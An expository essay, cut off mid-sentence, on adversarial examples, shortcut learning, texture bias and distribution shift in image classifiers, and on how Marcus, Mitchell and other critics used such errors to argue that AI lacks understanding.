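# Adversarial Fragility, Shortcut Learning and Texture Bias in Critics' Arguments about AI Understanding

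## Four kinds of failure and the claim they were used to support

Deep learning builds computer programs from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, engineers gather many labelled photographs and use an optimisation procedure to adjust the numerical settings of a large mathematical function, called a neural network, until its answers agree with the labels. During the 2010s, these networks reached human-level scores on some standard tests of object recognition, but researchers kept finding errors that people do not make. One network labelled a picture of a school bus "ostrich" after faint changes to the image, and networks that could recognise cows on grass missed them on a beach. In 2018 and 2019, several prominent critics cited such errors to argue that image and text systems do not understand what they process.

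The errors also supported a warning, which Mitchell (2019) gave in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, that the most dangerous thing about AI is that people will trust it too much without knowing its limits. Mitchell quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who in his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm* contrasts the popular fear of computers clever enough to seize control with the problem as he sees it: "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

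Whether the errors support the claim about understanding depends on the kind of error, and the critics cited several kinds. Four terms cover most of their examples, namely adversarial fragility, shortcut learning, texture bias and natural distribution shift. These terms make sense only if one knows how a network learns its rule.

### How a test can miss what a network learned

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories. To train one, engineers pick a loss function L, which yields a large number when the classifier gives the right label a low probability and a number near zero when it is confident and correct. Write x for an image, y for its label, θ for the network's adjustable settings and P for the source of the data. Training looks for a θ that makes this quantity small:

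mean of L(θ, x, y) over examples (x, y) from P

The procedure takes a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each setting would affect the loss, adjusts every setting slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The formula for the loss contains no term for how the classifier should reach its answers, so any rule that lowers the mean loss counts as an improvement.

To check the result, engineers hold back a random part of the data and measure the network's accuracy on it. This is a same-distribution test, also called an i.i.d. test (for "independent and identically distributed"). It detects a network that has only memorised its training pictures, but not one that relies on a regularity also present in the held-back data.

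Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers put stars and moons in the other positions. It had learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about the shapes themselves. The training data could not have corrected this mistake, because position predicted the label just as well as shape did.

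The same paper sorts decision rules into four nested levels. The widest contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever a white pixel appears, which fails even on the training pictures because moons have white pixels too. The second contains the rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these are overfitted, meaning that they break down on new pictures from the same source. The third contains the rules that also pass a same-distribution test. For stars and moons, at least three rules do so, which go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The innermost level contains the intended rule, shape, which keeps working when the data change. A same-distribution test cannot distinguish these three rules, so a tester has to break the regularity on purpose, by moving the objects to rule out position or by varying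 their size to rule out pixel counting.

The network in the example was fully connected, so each pixel location had its own settings. A convolutional network, the design behind most image classifiers of the period, applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that it could not have taken this shortcut. A failure therefore depends on both the network and the data, and may not occur in another design. Which solution counts as "intended" also depends on the purpose of the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) discusses sorting photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds, a task in which networks often rely on the background. This is a mistake if the aim is to classify the bird, but if the aim is to classify the habitat, the background is the right thing to use and the bird is the distraction.

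### The four terms

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually a very small one, that someone finds by searching for a change that makes a given model err. Adversarial fragility is the weakness that such a search exposes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formula. Let δ be the change and ε the largest size allowed, for instance a limit on how far any single pixel may move. The quantity of interest is then

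mean, over (x, y) from P, of the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) for any δ of size at most ε

They chose the set of allowed changes to capture similarity as people perceive it, so that the altered picture still deserves its old label.

Natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test data that arises without anyone altering inputs to fool the model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, draw the line at the pixels. A shift is natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images to make it. With Q for the new source of photographs, the quantity of interest is

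mean of L(θ, x, y) over examples (x, y) from Q

The important difference is between "largest" and "mean". The worst δ depends on θ, so the attacker has to probe the particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, call such changes "classifier-tailored". Q, by contrast, is the same for every model tested. Their own benchmark also takes an average, over fog, snow, blur and a dozen other kinds of damage to ordinary test photographs, so it is a synthetic shift with no adversary.

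Either of the two quantities can be high while the other is low. If one in a million of the allowed changes to each test photograph makes a classifier err, a random change will almost never cause a mistake, but a thorough search will find a change that does for every photograph. A classifier might also give the same answer under every change of size ε and still mislabel every cow on a beach. The two quantities are related, however. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) describes robustness to random corruption and robustness to attack as two measurements of the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Robustness to corruption is the probability that a randomly corrupted input falls outside that set, and robustness to attack is the probability that an ordinary input lies farther than ε from every point in it. The set can take up very little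 space and still pass close to every ordinary input, so a classifier can be robust to corruption but not to attack.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere because it uses something other than the intended feature. Often it uses a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right label in the training data but isn't part of what makes the label right. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) makes this precise by splitting each input into a core part and a spurious part. Given the label, the core part has the same distribution in training and testing, while the distribution of the spurious part changes. In the toy example, a star's appearance is the core part and its position is the spurious part.

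*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes two origins of spurious cues. Some come from the world. Waterbirds, for example, really do spend more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when every waterbird picture carries the same photographer's signature. In both cases the correlation is a property of the data, and a shortcut exists only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

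Texture bias is a tendency to classify by surface pattern rather than shape when the two suggest different categories. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the fur and the outline match, so a tester can't tell which one the network used. A tester can detect the bias only in pictures where they conflict. Unlike the grass in the cow-and-grass case, fur is part of the animal being classified. Geirhos and colleagues describe the fault as equating one real attribute of the object with its whole definition.

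### One error under several names

These four terms describe different aspects of an error, so all four can apply to a single mistake. "Adversarial" describes how someone found the input. "Shortcut" describes the rule that the network learned. "Texture bias" describes which cue the network relies on when cues conflict, and "distribution shift" describes how the test data differ from the training data.

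The clearest case is ImageNet-A, a test set. ImageNet is the photograph collection, usually used with 1,000 categories, on which most of the classifiers in this dispute were trained. To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded large numbers of new pictures for 200 of those categories and discarded every one that ResNet-50, a standard network, classified correctly. For dragonflies they began with 81,413 photographs from the nature website iNaturalist. The filter left 8,925, a second pass to vary the types of error left 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 of these by hand. They estimate that people label about 90% of the finished set correctly. DenseNet-121, a different network that was not used in the filtering, labelled around 2% correctly.

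A dragonfly picture that the network misclassifies fits several of the four kinds of failure. It counts as a natural distribution shift because nobody altered the pixels and the photographs differ measurably from ImageNet's own. It also resembles an adversarial example because the researchers kept it for making a particular model fail, though they searched through existing pictures rather than through changes to one picture. Looking over the failures, they judged that networks relied too heavily on colour and texture, as with the dragonflies, and on background, associating wood with nails and snow with shovels, so texture bias and shortcuts are involved as well. Taori and colleagues put the set in its own category, "adversarially filtered", within their natural shifts.

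Other papers also don't separate these failures cleanly. Geirhos and colleagues describe an adversarial attack as a test on worst-case data from a different distribution, and suggest that adversarial examples are at least partly a result of shortcut learning. This fits their broader thesis that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of one underlying problem. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) still lists texture bias as a shortcut.

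Using these overlapping terms loosely harms arguments about understanding, though a working researcher might reasonably accept the overlap because it does little harm for most engineering purposes. A successful search for a bad input shows that one exists, but not how often similar inputs occur. A drop in accuracy on new photographs shows that something failed to carry over, but not which rule was at fault. A critic who uses an error to judge the whole system needs to say which of these facts the argument relies on.

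### Two senses of "understanding"

The verdict is also ambiguous. In one sense, understanding a concept means being able to apply it correctly across varied situations. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, use this sense and show why ordinary test scores are weak evidence of such understanding. They took two neural networks that did well on RAVEN, a large set of machine-generated puzzles modelled on a matrix-completion IQ test, and wrote new puzzles about concepts the networks had already encountered, such as sameness along a row. One network dropped from 89% on the standard test to 62% on the sameness puzzles, and the other from 73% to 49%. An earlier problem with RAVEN was that its creators generated the wrong answers in a way that let networks score above 90% from the answer choices alone, without seeing the puzzle.

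In the other sense, to understand is to process the input as people do. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, report that until recently AI researchers generally agreed that their systems did not understand data "in the way humans do". They argue that human understanding depends on concepts, by which they mean internal causal models of things and events. They leave open whether vast systems of statistical correlation could produce abilities equivalent to human understanding and, if they could, whether it would still make sense to call the solutions "shortcuts".

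*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from cognitive science. Performance is what a system does under particular test conditions, and competence is the underlying ability the test is supposed to measure. A system can succeed in one sense and fail in the other. The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. In each, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's model o3, which received the grids as numbers, got 75.6% right in one setting, against 73% for people. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the intended answer was the colour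 in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the rarest values, sorted them and returned the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

The comparison with people is rough because people saw pictures rather than numbers, and the researchers could not classify roughly 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. When o3 worked from pictures, its score instead understated what it had grasped, since it produced the right grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time.

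Both senses are still used in the dispute. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, treat the line between genuine and apparent understanding as an open question, and think that those who reduce language models to memorised patterns misjudge what a simple training objective can produce. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested a range of models on 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best model got 63% of the grids right but solved all ten on fewer than 24% of the puzzles, which is a poor result if understanding means consistent application. However, the models' internal representations of puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, clustered together even when the puzzles' rules and scenes had little in common. The study tested only models with downloadable weights, so its results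 don't cover the strongest commercial systems.

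## How four critiques of 2018 and 2019 listed the failures together

Four texts from 2018 and 2019 show how critics argued from striking errors to a conclusion about whether AI understands. The earliest is *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), which the psychologist Gary Marcus of New York University published in January 2018. He raised ten concerns about deep learning and concluded that the field must supplement it with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that solve unfamiliar problems with human-like flexibility. Mitchell's essay on the barrier of meaning appeared in the *New York Times* on 5 November 2018, and the journal *Information* reprinted it with references the following year.

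Marcus then wrote *Rebooting AI* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis (Marcus and Davis, 2019). Their chapter on deep learning includes a series of misread pictures. According to the publisher's summary, their remedy is to give machines common sense and deep understanding instead of relying on statistical analysis of ever larger datasets. In October 2019 *Nature* ran *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are So Easy to Fool*, a feature by the freelance writer Douglas Heaven (Heaven, 2019). Heaven drew heavily on interviews with researchers, so the argument is partly theirs.

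All four texts mix errors that arose in different ways, and the table below sorts their main examples by origin. "Found by search" covers adversarial perturbations and the stickers, patches and printed objects that researchers designed by a similar search. A "designed change" is one that researchers chose in advance and applied to every model alike. The last row lists errors on unaltered inputs for which the cited work did not establish a cause.

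| How the error came about | Marcus | Mitchell | Marcus and Davis | Heaven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | Stripes read as a school bus; defaced stop sign read as a speed limit; 3D-printed turtle read as a rifle; altered game screens | Minuscule changes to photographs; stickers on a stop sign; voice commands hidden in music | Turtle read as a rifle; baseball as an espresso; piggy bank as a tiger cat; banana with a sticker as a toaster; altered stop sign | Stickers on a stop sign; lion read as a library; penguin seen in wavy lines; altered game screens |
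| Designed change | Breakout with a moved paddle or an extra wall | Odd lighting and image filters; an elephant pasted into a living room; a moved paddle | None | None |
| Familiar object in an unfamiliar view | None | None | School bus in an odd position read as a snowplow | Rotated objects |
| Shortcut, shown or suspected | Irrelevant sentence added to a reading test; dunes taken for nudes | Irrelevant text added to a reading test | None | Colour and background, named as causes |
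| Texture bias | None | None | None | Texture, named as a cause |
| Natural distribution shift | None | None | None | Mushroom read as a pretzel; dragonfly as a manhole cover |
| Unaltered input, cause not established | Parking sign captioned as a refrigerator | "Bareheaded" transcribed as "bear headed"; a pig's pen translated as a writing pen | An implausible caption from the program that misread the parking sign | None |

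The texture row is nearly empty partly because Robert Geirhos and colleagues published the main experiment on texture bias at the end of November 2018, after Marcus's paper and Mitchell's essay. Marcus and Davis's book came later and could have used the experiment, but *Bibliography for Rebooting AI* lists only a different 2018 paper by Geirhos, on how people and networks generalise. Readers who remember these critiques as being about texture are probably thinking of later discussions.

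### Two errors that nobody engineered

Marcus's ninth concern is that deep learning gives good answers over a large part of a domain and yet is "easily fooled". In some of his examples, researchers deliberately made a network mistake yellow-and-black stripes for a school bus, lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs, or a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. He also lists two errors that nobody was trying to cause. A captioning program described a parking sign covered in stickers as a well-stocked refrigerator, and British police software confused sand dunes with nudes.

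The parking sign comes from *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014), which describes a program built at Google that writes one-sentence captions for photographs. One network turns the photograph into a list of numbers. Another uses those numbers to write the sentence one word at a time, estimating each next word from the picture and the words so far. The researchers paid two people per photograph to score the caption from 4 (no errors) down to 1 (unrelated to the picture). The program's captions for 1,000 photographs from one large collection averaged 2.72, while captions written by people for a different collection averaged 3.89. The paper shows a selection of photographs and captions grouped by score.

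The stickers on the parking sign were part of the scene, and no one in this procedure altered a photograph or searched for one that would defeat the program. This is easy to miss in Marcus's list because the stop signs that follow also had stickers, which researchers had chosen to cause the error.

The reason for the refrigerator caption is unclear. Vinyals and colleagues report that 80% of the program's top-ranked captions already appeared in the training data. The program might well have reused a sentence about a crowded refrigerator because the sign was crowded with small coloured shapes, but the researchers didn't test this. The error may not involve a distribution shift, since some of the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. The program made many mistakes, and this could be an ordinary one.

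The story about dunes rests on a remark to the *Telegraph* by Mark Stokes, head of digital forensics at London's Metropolitan Police. According to Alphr's *The UK police's porn-hunting AI*, Stokes said that the force's software sometimes flagged pictures of deserts as indecent, that many people have deserts as screensavers, and that the software seemed to mistake the sand for skin. If Stokes was right, this was a shortcut based on colour. But his remark came with no count of errors and no test in which someone changed the colour of the sand. Alphr says only that the police were using machine learning, which includes many methods besides deep networks.

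These two errors are therefore poorly documented, but they are better examples for a critic than the turtle in that they came up during ordinary testing or use. The turtle was classified as a rifle only because researchers worked out a pattern for its shell and printed it.

### The altered Breakout game

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The company DeepMind trained networks to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. A widely circulated video credited the Breakout network with realising that the best technique is to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus objects that the network had no idea what a tunnel or a wall is and had only learned which moves raise the score in particular situations. Psychologists who study animals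 call this kind of mistaken credit "overattribution".

Marcus's evidence comes from *Schema Networks*, a 2017 paper by Kansky, Silver and colleagues at the company Vicarious. They trained A3C, a more efficient successor to the method in the video, on 200,000 frames of the standard game, then tested it without further training on altered versions. In one, the paddle was a few pixels higher. In another, a wall stood in the middle of the screen, so the player had to aim around it. A third had a block of bricks that jumped to a random place whenever the ball hit it. A fourth had no bricks, and the player had to keep three balls in the air.

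A3C averaged 0.60 points with the raised paddle and 9.55 with the extra wall, while the researchers' own program averaged 41.42 and 35.22. The researchers explain that A3C learns a policy, a direct link from what is on the screen to what to do next, and that a policy for one layout may be useless in another. Their program planned its moves from small rules of cause and effect it had learned, such as what happens when the ball meets the paddle, and these rules still held when the layout changed.

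Kansky and colleagues also tested more directly whether the programs had learned what causes rewards. They trained both on a version in which six colours of brick earned a point and two colours lost one, with the colours scattered at random. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other, so a player that had learned which colours earned points should aim for the good side. The researchers' program did so and averaged 5.77 points. A3C showed no preference, averaging −3.80 when it received only the image and 1.55 when it also received information about the objects in it.

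The exact numbers are weak evidence. The paper gives no score for A3C on the standard game, so it doesn't show how far the performance fell. With the raised paddle, A3C's scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points. Vicarious also trained A3C itself rather than using DeepMind's own player. The paper reports no test of people to support its claim that they have no trouble with the altered games. The direction of the result is still clear, since the researchers' program outscored A3C by more than one standard deviation in every altered version.

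This is a distribution shift that researchers designed. They chose the changes in advance, kept the game's physics the same, and gave every program the same versions. The test suits Marcus's claim well, because a player with a working concept of a paddle ought to cope when the paddle moves up a little. But Marcus then says that a team led by Sandy Huang had constructed "comparable adversarial examples" in several games. Those examples came from a search for changes that make a player fail, rather than from simple changes chosen in advance.

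### From the errors to missing understanding

Marcus also proposes a single cause for most of the problems on the list. The proposal goes back to a 1997 experiment in which Marcus trained small networks to return whatever number they received. The networks got each number as binary digits, and every training example was even. They learned to copy those numbers and some even numbers they hadn't seen, but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, for example, a network returned 14.

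In binary, every even number ends in 0, so no training example required a 1 in the last place. The rule "copy the other digits and end with 0" fitted the examples just as well as "copy everything". Marcus calls the region around the training examples the "training space" and argues that networks can fill in gaps inside it but can't generalize beyond it. On this view, deep networks' need for large amounts of data, their vulnerability to fooling and their trouble with transfer can all be seen as extensions of the same limitation.

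This explanation fits the Breakout result, because no training frame showed a raised paddle, and the stripes, which look nothing like an ordinary photograph. It fits tiny perturbations less easily, because a picture that differs invisibly from a correctly labelled photograph is, pixel by pixel, about as close to familiar data as a new picture can be. Marcus would need to argue that such a picture leaves the training space in a direction in which real photographs never vary, but the paper doesn't. The parking sign is also hard to explain this way if the photograph came from the same source as the training data.

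Marcus also moves between the two senses of understanding described earlier. In the Breakout argument, he considers whether a concept works across situations. Later, he considers whether a system makes the same kinds of mistakes as people, writing that "no healthy human being" would mistake a turtle for a rifle or a parking sign for a refrigerator. He is warning about hype there, and replying to Andrew Ng's suggestion that AI can probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. The reply holds regardless of what caused the errors, because Ng's claim was about what the systems can do.

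Mitchell separates the examples more carefully. She begins her essay with everyday errors, such as a phone that transcribed "bareheaded" as "bear headed" and a translation program that mistook a pig's pen for a writing pen. She then describes failures involving reading tests, odd lighting and altered games, and says they show that programs fail when a situation differs even slightly from their training. After these, she turns to adversarial examples, which she calls "even more worrisome" because a malicious hacker could exploit them. She thus separates them because they are dangerous, and doesn't say whether they are better or worse evidence about understanding.

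Mitchell then concludes from all of this that the programs do not understand their inputs or outputs "in any humanlike way", and that this leaves them open both to unexpected errors and to attacks. At the start of the essay, the errors underscore the lack of understanding, and at the end the lack of understanding explains the errors. That isn't circular if the lack of understanding is the best explanation of the errors, but showing this requires comparing it with other explanations, which the essay, a short newspaper piece, doesn't do. It mostly treats the lack of understanding as something that people who work with AI already know.

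The book's picture of a school bus in an unusual position suggests another form of the argument. Marcus (2020) used a tipped-over bus to illustrate "pointillistic intelligence", which works in many cases and fails in others that seem quite similar. On this view, someone who knows what a school bus is will also recognise one lying on its side, so a system that fails to do so never had the concept. The strength of this argument depends on who decides that two cases are similar. People find the upright bus and the tipped one similar because they know the bus is the same object, even though the two pictures are very different when compared pixel by pixel.

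Heaven writes that researchers knew deep networks "do not actually understand the world", and then explains why the networks are fragile. For a network that has learned to recognise aircraft, patches of colour, texture or background might be as good a guide as wings. Heaven adds that this also means "a very small change in the input" can tip the network into a different answer. But a network that recognises aircraft by the sky behind them would probably fail on an aircraft in a hangar, which is a large change to the picture. It doesn't follow that an invisible change to a picture of an aircraft in the sky will also make it fail. For that, the network would have to use non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in the data but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Some features of background or texture may be like that, but the article gives no evidence that they are.

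The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Heaven interviewed, offers a more general diagnosis, that deep networks lack a good model of how to pick out what matters. A person shown a doctored picture of a lion still recognizes the lion by its ears, tail and mane, and ignores incidental details. Bengio says that people know which features matter from "a deep understanding of the structure of the world". Attending to the wrong features could cause errors with backgrounds, textures and tiny perturbations, but this shared cause is a hypothesis, and the fact that all these errors occur doesn't confirm it.

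### The researchers' own labels

The researchers who ran the experiments had already mixed these categories, often using the language of attack for tests that involved no attack on a particular model. Kansky and colleagues describe deep networks as "easily fooled" by variations of Breakout that they had designed by hand. The title of the paper that presented the school bus on its side includes the phrase "easily fooled by strange poses of familiar objects". Hendrycks and colleagues call their collection of unaltered but difficult photographs "natural adversarial examples", and Heaven follows them in reporting that natural images can "trick" classifiers.

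Language research has the same problem. Robin Jia and Percy Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* added irrelevant sentences to reading tests. Mitchell cites it among the everyday failures, before the essay turns to adversarial examples. The study Mitchell cites among those failures for noise in face images also has "adversarial attacks" in its title. Mitchell tried to separate the two groups, but the essay cites adversarial work in both.

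Marcus calls Huang's altered game screens adversarial examples, while Heaven writes that Huang's team made the AI players lose by adding "one or two random pixels". The difference matters because ordinary play often includes random noise but rarely carefully chosen pixels.

A later essay by Marcus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus, also lists the errors together. It describes a system that labelled an apple an iPod because someone had put a piece of paper reading "iPod" in front of it, alongside the overturned bus that a system labelled a snowplow. The first error depends on a misleading written word and the second on an unfamiliar view, but the essay introduces a single field of research on "errors like these".

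### Two replies from 2015

Researchers had already argued about what such errors mean. A 2013 paper showed that invisible changes could make a network mislabel a photograph, and a 2014 paper showed that networks would confidently label meaningless patterns. The press took both as signs that deep learning was deeply flawed. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, replied in *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws* (2015) that nearly all machine-learning methods have the same weakness.

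One of Lipton's examples is logistic regression, a much simpler method that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds the results. If the input has thousands of features, an attacker can change the answer by pushing one of them to an extreme value without changing the others. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, can go wrong if a single answer changes at the last step. Recognisable pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, and a classifier that must choose one of its categories will assign even meaningless patterns to one of them. Lipton concludes that the findings are shocking only to someone who expected these networks to exhibit human-like cognition. Lipton grants that images are somewhat different because pixels can take only a limited range of values, and that the networks' human-level scores made the errors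 more surprising.

Ian Goodfellow, then a research scientist at Google, followed with a list of misconceptions about adversarial examples. Goodfellow (2015), in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, reports finding them for every kind of model tested, including nearest neighbour, which gives an input the label of the most similar stored example. Deep networks trained on inputs perturbed to fool them (adversarial training) were the most resistant models tried up to then. Goodfellow says adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally but still matter, because real adversaries such as spammers exist and because training on adversarial examples can reduce errors on ordinary inputs.

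Lipton and Goodfellow disagreed about how practical an attack is. Lipton thought an attacker would need access to the model. Goodfellow answered that adversarial examples made for one model often work on another with a different design and different training data, so an attacker can build a substitute and practise on that. He also argued from this that it must be possible to classify the examples correctly, because if human brains made the same kind of mistakes as these models, the examples would carry over to people and look like optical illusions, which they don't.

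If nearest neighbour and logistic regression can be fooled in the same way, a fooled network is poor evidence that deep learning in particular is the wrong approach, or that the remedy is to add some other technique. Marcus partly concedes this in a footnote, where he notes that earlier neural networks had similar problems and recalls one that gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". But these replies don't show that the networks understand anything. Few people would say that nearest neighbour understands photographs, so Marcus and Mitchell could accept the replies in full without changing their conclusion. Lipton, whom Marcus thanks for comments on the 2018 paper, also thought it unrealistic to expect human-like cognition from these networks.

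Goodfellow's account of the cause gives Marcus some support, because it is close to the idea of a training space. Goodfellow argues that deep networks behave too much like linear models, which become far too confident when they extrapolate a long way from their training data, and that this explains many of the errors on both perturbed photographs and meaningless patterns. The difficulty about distance remains, however, since the perturbed photograph still looks the same as the original.

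Neither reply deals with errors that occur without a search for a bad input. Nearest neighbour is also easy to attack, but that doesn't explain why A3C failed when the paddle moved up a few pixels, or why a captioning program described an ordinary photograph of a sign as a refrigerator.

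## The school bus read as an ostrich: small changes found by search

The school bus that became an ostrich was one of a set of photographs that researchers at Google and their collaborators altered by computer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started with pictures that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. Write x for the picture, r for the change and l for the wrong label. They wanted

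the smallest r for which the network labels x + r as l

with every value in the new picture still a possible brightness. Finding the exact answer is too hard for a deep network, so they approximated it with an optimisation procedure that lowers two things together: the size of the change and the network's loss for the label l. This is training turned around. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the network's settings, whereas the search holds the settings fixed and adjusts the picture.

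For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, Szegedy and colleagues chose "ostrich" as the target label. Over 64 pictures, the typical change to a pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small to see. They picked the published examples at random, and they report that the search succeeded for every network and picture they tried.

Random changes were far less harmful. On pictures of handwritten digits, changes found by search with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

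The errors also carried over between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Changes designed for a network trained on one half caused an error rate of only 5.9% in a network trained on the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the changes to a typical size of 0.1 raised the error rate to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. Because the errors also occurred in a network trained on different data, they are hard to attribute to accidents of one network's training.

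It was unclear why a network that did so well on new pictures did so badly on near-copies of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the misclassified inputs are extremely rare but lie close to almost every ordinary picture, much as there is a fraction close to every number.

### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation. A linear classifier, such as logistic regression, adds up weighted input values. With enough inputs, changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large change in the total.

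A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 input values. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and an attacker may move each value by 0.007. (Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.007 for one ImageNet classifier because it matched the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file records.) To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker increases every value that has a positive weight and decreases every value that has a negative one. Each change then adds 0.01 × 0.007 = 0.00007 to the score, and together they add

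150,528 × 0.00007 ≈ 10.5

If each value instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, most of the contributions cancel out. What is left typically grows with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.00007 ≈ 0.03

Suppose that a positive score means "school bus" and that the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic formula. A picture with a score of 5 gets a school-bus probability of over 99%. An aligned change that lowers the score to −5.5 reduces that probability to below 1%. A random change leaves the score at almost exactly 5. Random noise would typically have to be about 180 times as large to move the score by 5, and noise that large would obscure the picture.

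This is why failure under attack is weak evidence of failure under ordinary noise. The gap between the aligned and random effects widens as pictures get larger, because the aligned effect grows in proportion to the number of values and the random effect grows only with the square root of that number.

A deep network has no single list of weights from pixels to score, but a computer can calculate how a slight increase in each pixel value would affect the loss. These numbers form the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues' "fast gradient sign method" moves every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

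δ = ε × sign(gradient of L(θ, x, y) with respect to x)

If deep networks behave roughly like linear classifiers near a given picture, this single step should be enough to fool them. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, it made one deep network misread 89.4% of the test pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits easily. The step also fooled a simple linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The most damaging pattern for that classifier is the signs of its weights, and the researchers note that people can't readily see how this pattern relates to 3s and 7s.

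The explanation also accounts for errors that carry over from one network to another. If the direction of the change matters most, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, then a direction that causes errors in one network will probably cause them in another. On this view, the bad inputs form broad regions rather than the scattered points that Szegedy and colleagues had imagined.

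Later measurements didn't support the strict form of this explanation. Common networks are piecewise linear, which means that they are exactly linear within each small region of the input space, but the linear function changes from one region to the next. The strict explanation assumes that a picture and its altered copy lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the path towards the altered copy crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. Many small changes can add up without exact linearity, so that part of the explanation may well still hold, but it can't be the whole explanation for deep networks.

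### Training against the search

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training on handwritten digits. Half of the loss came from ordinary digits and half from altered copies, which they kept recomputing as the network changed. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as expected if random changes barely move the score.

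Mądry and colleagues later made this more systematic by training the network to minimize their formula for the worst-case loss. Their method nests one search inside another. The inner search takes several small steps to find a change that raises the loss, pulling the change back whenever it exceeds the limit ε. The outer search then adjusts the network's settings to lower the loss on the altered pictures. The result depends on the chosen limit, because the network isn't trained on larger changes.

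Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, give recent figures for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs in ten categories. They attacked two networks of the same design, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of test pictures that each network classified correctly, which is usually called robust accuracy when the pictures are under attack.

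| Largest change to any value (scale of 0 to 255) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

Adversarial training clearly works, though it somewhat lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. More than a third of the pictures still fail at a limit of 8, and the protection mostly disappears when the limit doubles. These aren't record scores, because they come from networks that Crawford and colleagues built for analysis. The true scores could also be lower, since these count only the errors that one method of attack found. Twelve years after the ostrich result, a standard defence had reduced the weakness on small pictures but not removed it.

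### Patterns that are real but fragile

Both early explanations treat adversarial examples as a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks are responding to patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two categories, and y equal to +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

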